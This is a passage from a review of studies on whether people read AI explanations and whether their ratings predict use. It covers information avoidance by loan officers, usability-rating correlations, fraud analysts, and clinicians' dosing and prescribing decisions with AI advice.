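The second study made the explanation harder to read by replacing the line with written directions ("left, up, right, up…"), which gave the same route but required participants to trace it themselves. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the line, and about as many as people who had no explanation. The third study made mistakes very easy to see by turning the line blue after it had crossed a wall. None of the fifteen people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though the group was small and the study was exploratory.

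The fourth study paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. Overreliance was lower at 50 cents, as the model predicts for a higher G. But the comparison included people who had no explanations, so it shows that people check the AI more carefully when correct answers earn more, without isolating the effect on reading explanations.

In these four studies, any explanation was already on the screen, and the researchers inferred from the errors people avoided that they had used it. The fifth study came closer to measuring whether people choose to consult an explanation. Participants could solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The pay for the second option started at 50 credits, then fell each time they chose it and rose each time they refused it, until it approached the point at which they had no preference. The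 pay they were willing to give up measured how much they valued the explanation.

People valued explanations more when the task was harder and when the explanation was easier to read. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted line in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

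The results support the idea that people weigh effort against reward, at least roughly. They are weaker evidence of how often doctors would read an explanation. As Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, the mazes were a low-stakes game and the explanations were perfect. A list of feature scores contains no sign of error as obvious as a line running through a maze wall. A doctor can read that a fast pulse counted heavily and still not know whether the recommendation is right, so q may be much lower in practice than in the mazes.

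### Loan officers who would rather not know

People may leave an explanation unread to save effort, but they also sometimes decline information because knowing it would be unpleasant or inconvenient. Economists call this information avoidance. *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), a working paper by the economist Chan, tests whether people avoid explanations of AI predictions for this reason.

In *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), 2,512 online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. Each reviewed a pair of $10,000 loan requests from unemployed people who needed money to live on, with details such as the borrowers' income, race, gender and family size. An AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. The loans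 were real, and the lender followed a participant's decision if it was picked in a random draw.

The study randomly assigned participants to one of two bonus schemes. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary by the research library Altiorem, a neutral group received $0.50 regardless of the loan's outcome, while the others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. The second group therefore had the same financial interest as the lender.

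*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) is the public registration of a planned experiment in which some participants always see an explanation, some never see one, and others choose. Some of those who can choose also get a hint about what the explanation might contain, which mentions either financial factors or demographics. In a further variation, participants learn whether each borrower's phone number is odd or even instead of the borrower's race and gender. One version of the explanation describes only vaguely how the AI works, another adds SHAP scores for financial features, and a third also includes scores for race and gender.

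The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the neutral group to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem reports that avoidance of explanations rose by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports an increase of about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

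The difference between the two bonus groups faded when the hint presented the explanation as purely financial, or when the borrowers' race and gender were hidden. Effort doesn't easily explain this, because an explanation about phone numbers takes about as long to read as one about race. The pattern fits Chan's interpretation that people who would profit from following the AI preferred not to find out that it penalised borrowers for being non-white or female.

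Participants had reason to expect that seeing the explanation would affect their decisions. When it showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to split the money equally, an increase of 40.6% according to Altiorem. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not account for the change. Someone whose bonus depended on repayment could therefore expect the explanation to make her choose between protecting her bonus and doing what she thought was right. If she didn't open it, she could follow the AI and tell herself she knew of nothing wrong.

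Other people did not accept this excuse. In a later part of the experiment, participants could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had followed the AI. They penalized people who had a stake in repayment and accepted biased recommendations by an average of 13.3% of earnings. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

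However, the bonus leaves most of the avoidance unexplained. More than half of those who could choose skipped the explanation, and the bonus accounts for only nine or ten points of that. Many people without a stake in repayment must have skipped it too, perhaps because they wanted to finish quickly or thought they already knew enough. The participants were all online and made a single decision for at most a dollar, whereas a professional loan officer has a salary, colleagues and possibly an auditor.

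This kind of avoidance is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because a loan officer could sincerely rate an explanation as very useful for detecting discrimination and avoid opening it for that reason. An overseer whose bonus depends on how many cases she clears has a similar incentive to skip any explanation that might require her to stop and investigate.

### Undervaluing a useful explanation

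Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict. According to its registration, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), participants guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, and a correct guess improved their chance of a bonus. They could buy a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

To find out what the explanation was worth to them, Chan used a standard procedure in which each person names the highest price she would pay and a price is then drawn at random. If the random price is no higher than hers, she buys at the random price, and otherwise she buys nothing. Naming a false figure gains her nothing, because her figure decides only whether she buys. (Willingness to pay can also serve to compare explanation tools.)

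Participants named a price for the explanation before and after receiving a private note. The borrower had been out of work for two years, which in the AI's training data usually meant dismissal. According to the note, this borrower had spent the gap in an accredited training programme. The AI's label was therefore probably wrong if the gap was the main reason for it, but the note hardly mattered if the AI had relied on something else. Participants could find out which was true only by reading the explanation, so the note should have made them willing to pay more for it.

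To see why, suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance the gap was the main reason. If it was, a borrower who was really in training repays 80% of the time. If the label rested on something else, the borrower repays 10% of the time. Without the explanation, the overall chance of repayment is 45%, so the participant's best guess is "default", which is right 55% of the time. With the explanation, she guesses "repaid" if it names the gap and "default" otherwise. These guesses are right 80% and 90% of the time, or 85% on average. If a correct guess pays $1, the explanation is worth $0.30. Before the note arrived, she would have guessed "default" whatever the explanation named, so it could only have satisfied her curiosity.

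In the experiment, the price people were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6% after they read the note, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. It rose by 23.7% among those given a short tutorial on the two possibilities. The fall may have been partly because everyone had already named a price without the note and lost interest by the second time. But people who had the tutorial also answered twice, and they were willing to pay more. It is more likely that people treated the note as a substitute for the explanation, when each made the other more useful.

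Overseers are often in this position, because they know things that the AI doesn't. A doctor may know that her patient's pulse is fast because he has just climbed the stairs. This knowledge makes the explanation more valuable, since it would show her whether the AI's recommendation depends on the pulse. But if she reasons like Chan's participants, she will feel that she already understands the patient and leave the explanation panel closed.

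### Cost, motive and error

A low consultation rate can therefore have at least three causes. Reading the explanations may not be worth the effort, because c is high or q is low. The overseer may have a motive for not knowing, which makes G small or even negative for her. Or she may underestimate what she would learn, in which case her guess at q is too low.

Some reasons for skipping an explanation matter more than others. If reading it takes too much time and effort, skipping it may be the right decision for everyone, as with the doctor who opened it 10% of the time. If the motive is financial, skipping it may benefit the loan officer but harm the borrowers. If she skips it because she has made an error, she is worse off too.

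They also need different remedies. A shorter explanation should raise the consultation rate if overseers are short of time, but it would do little for a loan officer who fears what the explanation contains. The lender would have to change her bonus or show her the explanation automatically. A tutorial like Chan's might help overseers who don't see how the explanation fits with what they already know, and it would cost much less than replacing the tool.

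## Laboratory tests of ratings, attention and performance

Most experiments on AI explanations show people an explanation on a screen, measure how well they make decisions, and end with a questionnaire, so researchers can test whether the explanations people rate highly are the ones that help them decide. Usability researchers had studied the same question about ordinary software for years, and their early findings conflicted.

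### Liking software and doing well with it

Nielsen and Levy (1994), in *Measuring Usability*, compared preference with performance in 57 published studies. In about three-quarters of them, users preferred the interface they performed best with. Frøkjær and colleagues (2000), however, analysed one experiment and a selection of conference papers and found no correlation between users' satisfaction, accuracy and speed.

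For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) requested the raw data behind 386 papers and obtained 73 usable data sets. Satisfaction correlated at 0.16 with effectiveness (for example, making few errors) and at 0.20 with efficiency (mostly speed). If these measures follow a bell curve, the more satisfied of two people is also the more accurate about 55% of the time.

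These results conflict less than they seem to. Nielsen and Levy counted how many studies found that people performed better with the interface they preferred, however small the advantage, whereas Hornbæk and Law measured the strength of the correlation. Satisfaction and effectiveness were positively correlated in 86% of the studies that Hornbæk and Law could check, even though the average correlation was only 0.16. Comparing whole interfaces also averages out differences between individuals. People made errors about 13% of the time with the interfaces they preferred and 18% with the others, a difference that could matter to a company choosing between two products.

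How closely ratings match performance also depends on when people give them. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, collected data from 90 usability tests, mostly of short jobs such as filing an expense report. When they averaged each person's results across tasks, ratings given right after each task correlated at 0.42 with the share of tasks completed, while ratings given once, at the end of the session, correlated at 0.24. For errors, the correlations were −0.45 and −0.16 respectively. These gaps are large, though the two kinds of rating came from partly different sets of tests.

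Researchers usually collect ratings of AI explanations at the end, so the lower figures are the better guide. Even these may be too high, because people using AI may not know how well they did. Someone filing an expense report generally knows whether it went through, and her satisfaction can reflect that, but a doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation may not find out for days. In six of Hornbæk and Law's studies, people estimated their own accuracy. The correlation between their estimates and their actual accuracy was only 0.22, which was not reliably different from zero.

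### Two explanations of a plate of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested ratings of AI explanations directly in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). Online participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

The AI gave one of two kinds of explanation. The first showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar. When it misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a participant could compare the pictures and see the mistake. The second listed the main ingredients the AI had identified, such as avocado and bacon on a plate of apples and beets.

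In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task (a simplified stand-in for the real job), in which the researchers told them the true fat content and asked what the AI would answer. In the other, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. The rest saw the recommendation alone or had no AI.

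| | Photographs of similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real decision: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's decisions preferred the photographs, while those who had to make the decisions themselves preferred the lists. The second group also found the lists more helpful and trusted the AI more when it gave them. Yet the photographs helped people catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was right, the small difference between photographs and lists could easily be due to chance.

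Since the AI was right three times out of four, overall accuracy works out to about 74% with photographs and 73% with lists. A developer who followed the ratings would therefore have lost almost no average accuracy, but much of the protection against AI errors. That is the wrong choice for a hospital that wants explanations as a safeguard.

People rated the AI as more helpful when it gave explanations than when it gave only recommendations (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5), and they were also more accurate with explanations (74% against 68%). The ratings were therefore a good guide to whether to give explanations, but not to which kind to give. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the findings are unlikely to be a fluke. Because the experiment compared only two kinds of explanation, it shows that the tool with higher ratings can be worse for catching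 errors, but not how often this happens.

The researchers also asked eleven people to think aloud while making the real decision. Eight preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people examine the explanations more closely. If so, a developer who interviews users as they work may learn which explanation they like when they study it, but misjudge which they will like on a busy day.

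### Making people think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to reduce overreliance on AI with "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick decision and prompt people to think. Participants had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave the expected carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour.

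Two simple designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs made people choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to get it. The analysis covered 199 people, most of whom tried two different designs.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost with the simple designs. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people were about equally accurate with both groups of designs.

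After using each design, people rated their agreement with "I would like to use this system frequently", the first item on the System Usability Scale. The simple designs averaged 3.78 out of 5 and the forcing designs 3.62. That difference and a similar one in trust could be due to chance, but people did rate the forcing designs reliably more complex. The correlations are stronger evidence that liking and performance conflict, because people who gave higher ratings for trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong.

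This has at least two possible explanations. People may follow bad advice because they trust it, or careful people may notice the bad advice and give the system a low rating. Either way, an overseer who is doing her job well can give a low rating.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among participants with a higher need for cognition, but these participants liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones (3.44 against 3.75). The others rated the designs about equally, and their improvement, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant.

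The article does not report how often people pressed the button to consult the AI. The button revealed the suggestion and the explanation together, so this rate would not have shown whether people wanted the AI's answer or its reasons.

### Explanations that few people read closely

For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare ways of presenting explanations and assumed that participants would read them. They changed the paper's subject when the data suggested otherwise.

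The analysis covers 283 people, each of whom predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants looked at grades, credits and family background and made a first prediction, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final one. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Depending on the participant's group, the AI gave no explanation, highlighted the important data in red and green, showed a bar chart of how much each item counted, or described the same information in text.

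In the second round of the study, the researchers tested attention by hiding an instruction in an explanation to pick the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one. Spillner and colleagues also report that people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

The 87% shows that most people did not read every explanation in detail, but it does not mean that people ignored 87% of explanations. The test appeared in the easiest case of the set, and everyone who saw it had already made the same choice as the AI, so they had little reason to read on. Some may also have read the instruction but been unwilling to give an answer they knew was wrong. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the test too well for it to identify careless participants.

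When the AI agreed with people, they took 54% as long to make their final choice as when it disagreed. This fits the cost-benefit model of when an explanation is worth reading. They took about four times as long with the text as with no explanation, and about three times as long with the bar chart. Much of the extra time was probably just spent reading the paragraph or finding the right bar.

People who took longer were not more accurate. Those who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than twenty seconds. This does not prove that reading does harm, because people spend longer on hard cases, and those who were slow to make a first choice were also slow to make a final one. But it does mean that time on the page can't be used as a simple measure of benefit.

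When the AI disagreed with people, the text explanation multiplied the odds that they would switch to its answer by about 6.5, and the bar chart by about 4.9, though both estimates are very uncertain. People with no experience of AI who saw the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). Across the whole study, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, about what the AI would have scored alone.

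Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire, but Spillner and colleagues do not compare the answers with reading times or decisions. The study therefore shows how people treated explanations without testing whether their ratings would have predicted this behavior.

### Professional fraud analysts

Online volunteers have little at stake and no expertise in dropout rates or carbohydrates. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues instead worked with three professional analysts who check purchases for a large online shop. The shop's AI gives each purchase a fraud risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most low-scoring purchases and declines high-scoring ones, and the analysts review those in between. They can approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

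The experiment gave the analysts 500 real past purchases in each of seven conditions, and about 15% of the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of the purchase, then also the risk score, and then the score with an explanation. Three conditions used established feature attribution methods. TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. TreeInterpreter traces a case through the trees and records how each feature changes the prediction. LIME makes small changes to the case, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. Each explanation showed the six most important features in green or red. The last two conditions were controls that highlighted random features or obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the purchase's timestamp.

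Amarasinghe and colleagues judged decisions by how much money the shop lost. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the shop $300, because it brings fees and may attract more fraud. They also assumed that declining an honest $100 purchase costs $80 on average, since the customer may pay another way or may never return. The table gives these losses as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned. The average time includes ten minutes for each escalated purchase.

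| What the analysts saw besides the purchase details | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 77% |
| Risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 82% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 81% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 83% |
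| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81% |

The risk score made the analysts much faster. Adding an explanation did not significantly change the revenue lost, their accuracy or how often they escalated. TreeSHAP slowed them by about 16 seconds per purchase and TreeInterpreter by about 14, while LIME's smaller delay was not statistically significant.

The analysts' ratings were more favourable. After each decision, they rated how confident they were and whether they had enough information. Real explanations raised the share of cases in which they said they were sure by over ten percentage points compared with the score alone. With random and irrelevant explanations, they were about as confident as with the score alone, but they rated their information as far worse, although they had all the same data.

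So the analysts' ratings showed that they could tell a sensible explanation from nonsense, but they made no better decisions with the sensible ones. In the pension experiment, by contrast, better explanations improved decisions but hardly raised satisfaction. Ratings apparently don't always reflect whether an explanation improves decisions.

The experiment included only three analysts, although no one else does this job for the shop. With roughly 75 frauds in each condition, it could have missed a modest benefit. The analysts also went through the conditions in order, and their confidence tended to rise over time. Practice could account for some of the extra confidence with real explanations, but not for the fall in the last two conditions. TreeSHAP came first among the explanations, so the analysts may have been slow with it partly because it was new to them.

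An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues (2021), with the same analysts and the same three methods, found that explanations improved accuracy. In that study, half the purchases were fraudulent, the analysts could not escalate, and every error counted equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute their different conclusion to a more realistic test. If they are right, even measured performance can be a poor predictor of performance on the job when the test is too simple.

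Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on the fraud study, describe a related experiment on choosing suitable reviewers for scientific papers. Most participants who saw text highlighted by standard explanation methods found the highlights helpful, yet they made worse decisions than people who had no explanation. Highlighting similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's own work improved decisions. This method points people to the information they need for the task rather than explaining the model.

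### From exposure to choice

Researchers who randomly assign which explanation each person sees, or which cases come with one, can be fairly confident that the explanation caused any difference in decisions. But participants in these experiments don't choose whether to consult an explanation. The experiments compare ratings with performance, and none reports whether people who rate an explanation highly will open it when it isn't shown automatically.

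When users can choose whether to open an explanation, their choices can determine how much a good one helps. Suppose an explanation lets doctors catch 15 more of every 100 AI errors when it is always on screen. A hospital then puts it behind a button, and doctors open it for 10% of patients. Assume it helps as much as before when they open it. If they open it equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, they catch only 1.5 more errors per 100. If they are selective and open it for 60% of the patients the AI is wrong about, they catch nine more.

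Spillner and colleagues found that people read for longer when the AI disagreed with them, which suggests that they might be selective. To test this, researchers could put the explanation behind its own button and count the presses. Spillner and colleagues plan to let people choose whether to see explanations. The presses would still only show what people do in a trial, not in live work.

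## Clinicians' ratings compared with what they looked at and decided

Most laboratory experiments on AI explanations used online volunteers. A few research teams have instead recruited doctors, asked them to rate an AI system or its explanations, and recorded what they looked at or decided. These studies provide the most direct evidence on whether ratings predict use, but their results conflict.

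### Doses for patients with sepsis

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested 86 intensive-care doctors on cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. For each case, taken from real hospital records, the doctor chose how much intravenous fluid to give over the next hour, and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Nobody knows the best doses for such patients, so the experiment could measure how the AI influenced doctors' choices but not whether patients would benefit.

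Each doctor worked through 16 cases, the first four for practice. In the other 12, the doctor saw either the patient's data alone or the data with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggested doses with an explanation. Every doctor saw all four versions, on different patients. The version shown for a given patient varied between doctors, so the researchers could compare doses for the same patient across versions.

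The AI had sorted past patients into 750 groups and learned a dose for each group. Its explanation listed the five measurements on which the new patient was most typical of her group. This showed the doctor why the AI had put the patient in that group, but not why patients in that group should get that dose. Several doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

When doctors saw the AI's suggestion, their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw only the data. When they also saw the explanation, the difference was 85 ml an hour. For the vasopressor, the two differences were the same. The explanation therefore had no detectable influence beyond that of the suggestion. Doctors also spent about as long on a case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds).

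Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Trainee doctors gave an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors had followed the AI when they saw an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports may not be a valid way to evaluate explanations for clinical experts.

That conclusion goes further than the result supports. The researchers measured how closely a doctor followed the AI by the difference between her dose and the AI's. A doctor who would have chosen the AI's dose anyway therefore counts as following it closely, whatever she thought of the explanation. And if the explanation influenced nobody, there was no influence for the ratings to predict. The average rating was a fair assessment of this tool, since the doctors found the explanations of little use and the explanations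 made little difference.

It is also possible that the explanation drew some doctors towards the AI's dose and pushed others away, leaving the average unchanged. To find out, the researchers would have to compare how closely each doctor followed the AI with and without explanations, then check whether the doctors who rated the explanations highly were the ones who moved closer to the AI's dose. The comparison would be very noisy, because each doctor saw only about three cases in each version.

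### Where doctors looked

The same team then observed doctors in a mock intensive-care room for *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, while a researcher played the nurse. The doctor prescribed doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw the AI's suggestion on a large screen, and could then change the doses.

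The screen showed four explanations alongside the AI's suggestion. One was a sentence on how much better the AI rated its suggestion than the alternatives. The others gave the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, the five most important measurements, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI. The researchers had invented the AI's suggestions, and the suggested doses were dangerously high or low for two of the six patients.

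Doctors were good at spotting unsafe suggestions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked all 38 participating doctors whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the doses automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of unsafe suggestions and 29% of safe ones.

The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 doctors. Their eyes paused on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the suggestion was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the suggestion itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 pauses with unsafe suggestions and 75 with safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in a group this small. The explanations also could do little to reveal an unsafe dose, because the researchers showed the same ones for a given patient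 whether the suggestion was safe or unsafe.

The doctors liked these explanations much more than the earlier group had liked theirs, rating them 3.2 overall on a scale from 0 to 4. But none of the four types showed a correlation between a doctor's rating of it and how often she had looked at it.

The explanation that showed three past cases illustrates why ratings and gaze can diverge. Doctors rated it only 1.4, clearly below their rating for the explanations in general. Yet relative to its size on the screen, it drew the most attention of the four explanations, 6.1 times as much as random looking would have produced, compared with 3.3 times for the list of important measurements. The past cases were mostly text, which takes longer to read than a chart. Doctors may also look for a long time at something confusing and take in something clear at a glance, so gaze is an imperfect measure of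 consultation, even though it doesn't depend on their memory or wish to please.

### What the missing correlations rule out

A study can miss a real correlation because it has too few participants. The chance that it will detect a correlation of a given size is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, a study of n people has 80% power when the true correlation r satisfies

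atanh(r) × √(n − 3) = 2.80.

Here atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which converts a correlation into a number whose random errors roughly follow a bell curve. For 19 doctors, the square root is 4, so atanh(r) must be 0.70, which makes r about 0.60. For 86 doctors, r is about 0.30.

| True correlation | Chance of detecting it with 19 doctors | Chance of detecting it with 86 doctors |
|---|---|---|
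| 0.16 | 10% | 31% |
| 0.30 | 24% | 81% |
| 0.60 | 79% | Over 99% |

The smallest value in the table, 0.16, is the average correlation between people's usefulness ratings and their logged use of ordinary software. Both studies would probably have missed a correlation of that size, and a study would need about 300 doctors to have an 80% chance of finding it.

These calculations use the number of doctors as the sample size, although the 2023 experiment recorded several decisions by each doctor. Each doctor rated the explanations only once, and decisions by the same doctor resemble one another, so another decision by the same doctor adds less information than a decision by a different doctor. The researchers seem to have counted decisions in at least some of their analyses, because their figures for the link between doctors' attitudes to AI and their doses fit a sample of about 516, or six decisions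 for each of the 86 doctors.

Noisy measurements make a correlation harder to find. A single question gives researchers only a rough measure of a doctor's opinion, as a few cases do of her habits. The expected observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(a × b), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures (the share of the variation in each that isn't noise). If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25, and a study of 86 doctors would fail to detect it more than a third of the time.

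The eye-tracking study included only 19 doctors, so it rules out very little. Even if the correlation in that sample was zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.45 to 0.45. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their non-significant results mean there was no effect or too few participants to detect one.

The 2023 experiment is more informative. If its observed correlation was close to zero, the interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.21. A correlation of 0.21 could matter to a researcher but would be nearly useless to a hospital, because between any two doctors, the one who rated the explanations higher would be the one who followed the AI more closely only 57% of the time.

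### Explanations that clinicians had to open

In both sepsis experiments, the explanation was on the screen whether or not the doctor wanted it. Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, made it optional. They gave 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals twelve written cases of patients on intravenous antibiotics and asked whether each patient could switch to oral ones. For some cases, the clinicians had only the usual information. For others, they also had an AI recommendation and could open explanations on separate pages.

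The clinicians opened an AI explanation only 9% of the time when one was available, but they rated the system well. It scored 72.3 on the System Usability Scale, where the average is about 68, and 3.6 out of 5 for usefulness. Most also said they would use such a system if they had it at work, according to *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, an account by CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study.

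Forty-two clinicians judging twelve cases each made 504 decisions. If they had the AI's help in half of them, they had about 252 opportunities to consult an explanation, and a rate of 9% means they did so about 23 times. *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions*, an article in the trade press, reports that just over half of the clinicians, so at least 22 people, opened an AI explanation at least once. On these figures, nearly everyone who opened an explanation did so only once.

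That pattern would suggest that people looked at the feature out of curiosity and decided they could do without it. The calculation assumes that cases were split evenly and that the 9% counts cases, not individual pages of explanation. If the calculation is right, 9% overstates how often these clinicians would have opened explanations after the novelty had worn off.

The clinicians had some reason not to return to the explanations. When they opened one, it took up about a quarter of their time on the case, probably around 37 seconds given the average case time of 148.5 seconds. They also often stuck to their own decision when the AI's recommendation was wrong, which left fewer errors for explanations to correct. In the cost-benefit model, c was therefore fairly high and q may have been low.

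The low consultation rate is consistent with the ratings because the questionnaires covered the whole system. A clinician can find a recommendation reassuring and the software easy to use without being interested in how the AI reached its answer. But someone who saw only the ratings could easily have assumed that clinicians liked the explanations too. A hospital can't tell from a usability score of 72.3 how often its staff will read the explanations.

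The clinicians also worked from written cases, so no patient was waiting and a wrong decision harmed no one. A doctor responsible for a real patient has more reason to check the AI's advice but usually less time, so the rate in clinical practice could be higher or lower.

Half of the clinicians disagreed that the system had changed their decisions, although as a group they were less likely to recommend switching when they had its help. *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions* suggests that those who disagreed may not have noticed its influence. That is possible, but many of them may have been right, because a group's decisions can shift even if half of its members are unaffected, and the clearest change occurred in just one of the twelve cases.

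### Ratings and acceptance of advice

One study of clinicians did find that ratings were associated with behaviour. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about ordering blood products before surgery, first on their own and then again after seeing an AI's advice. The advice included either the result alone, the result with SHAP scores, or the result with SHAP scores and a written clinical explanation.

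The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from a person's first answer to the AI's answer that she moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer).

Suppose a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the AI recommends six, and she settles on five. She has moved three of the four units towards the AI's recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its answer. This measure doesn't treat a doctor's initial agreement with the AI as a sign of its influence, whereas the distance between their final answers could. When the doctor and the AI agree from the start, the formula divides by zero and the researcher has to leave the decision out.

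The weight of advice measures how much the AI's advice as a whole influenced someone, so researchers have to compare the weight with and without an explanation to find the explanation's influence. The measure doesn't distinguish good advice from bad either. Festor and colleagues also calculated it and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe suggestions, although doctors were far more willing to stop the unsafe ones.

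In the study of blood products, the average weight of advice was about 0.5 with the result only, 0.6 with SHAP scores, and 0.7 with both SHAP scores and the clinical explanation. Usability scores rose in the same order, from 60 to 69 to 73, and so did trust and satisfaction. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* reports that trust, satisfaction and usability each correlated with acceptance.

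The match between ratings and decisions was weaker among clinicians from surgical departments. When they saw SHAP scores as well as the result, their average usability score rose from 58 to 68 and their satisfaction from 18 to 26, but the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.50. It reached 0.58 with the clinical explanation, and even that increase could be due to chance. This group had only about twenty people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, adding SHAP scores raised their ratings substantially while hardly affecting their decisions.

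### Why the results differ

This study and the sepsis experiments all showed the explanation automatically, so the way it appeared can't account for the conflict between them. Only Bolton and colleagues required clinicians to open the explanation.

The studies may conflict partly because they measured different behaviours. A doctor who trusts an AI may accept its answer without looking closely at its reasons, so her ratings could predict whether she accepts the answer but not where she looks. This could explain why the blood-product study and the eye-tracking study got different results. But the 2023 sepsis experiment measured something close to acceptance and found no correlation with ratings.

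A more promising explanation is that the studies compared different things. Nagendran and colleagues asked whether doctors who rated an explanation higher behaved differently from doctors who rated it lower. In the blood-product study, clinicians rated three formats, and both ratings and acceptance were higher for the formats with more information. If the researchers pooled the formats when calculating their correlations, this difference alone would have produced some correlation.

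The size of that effect can be estimated from the averages and spread of scores for each format. Even if satisfied clinicians accepted no more advice than dissatisfied ones within each format, pooling the three formats would give a correlation of about 0.2 between satisfaction and acceptance. That correlation would be statistically significant if the researchers treated all 189 pairs of scores (63 clinicians, three formats each) as independent. Satisfaction was also bound to be low for the result-only format, because the questionnaire asks about satisfaction with an explanation and that format had none.

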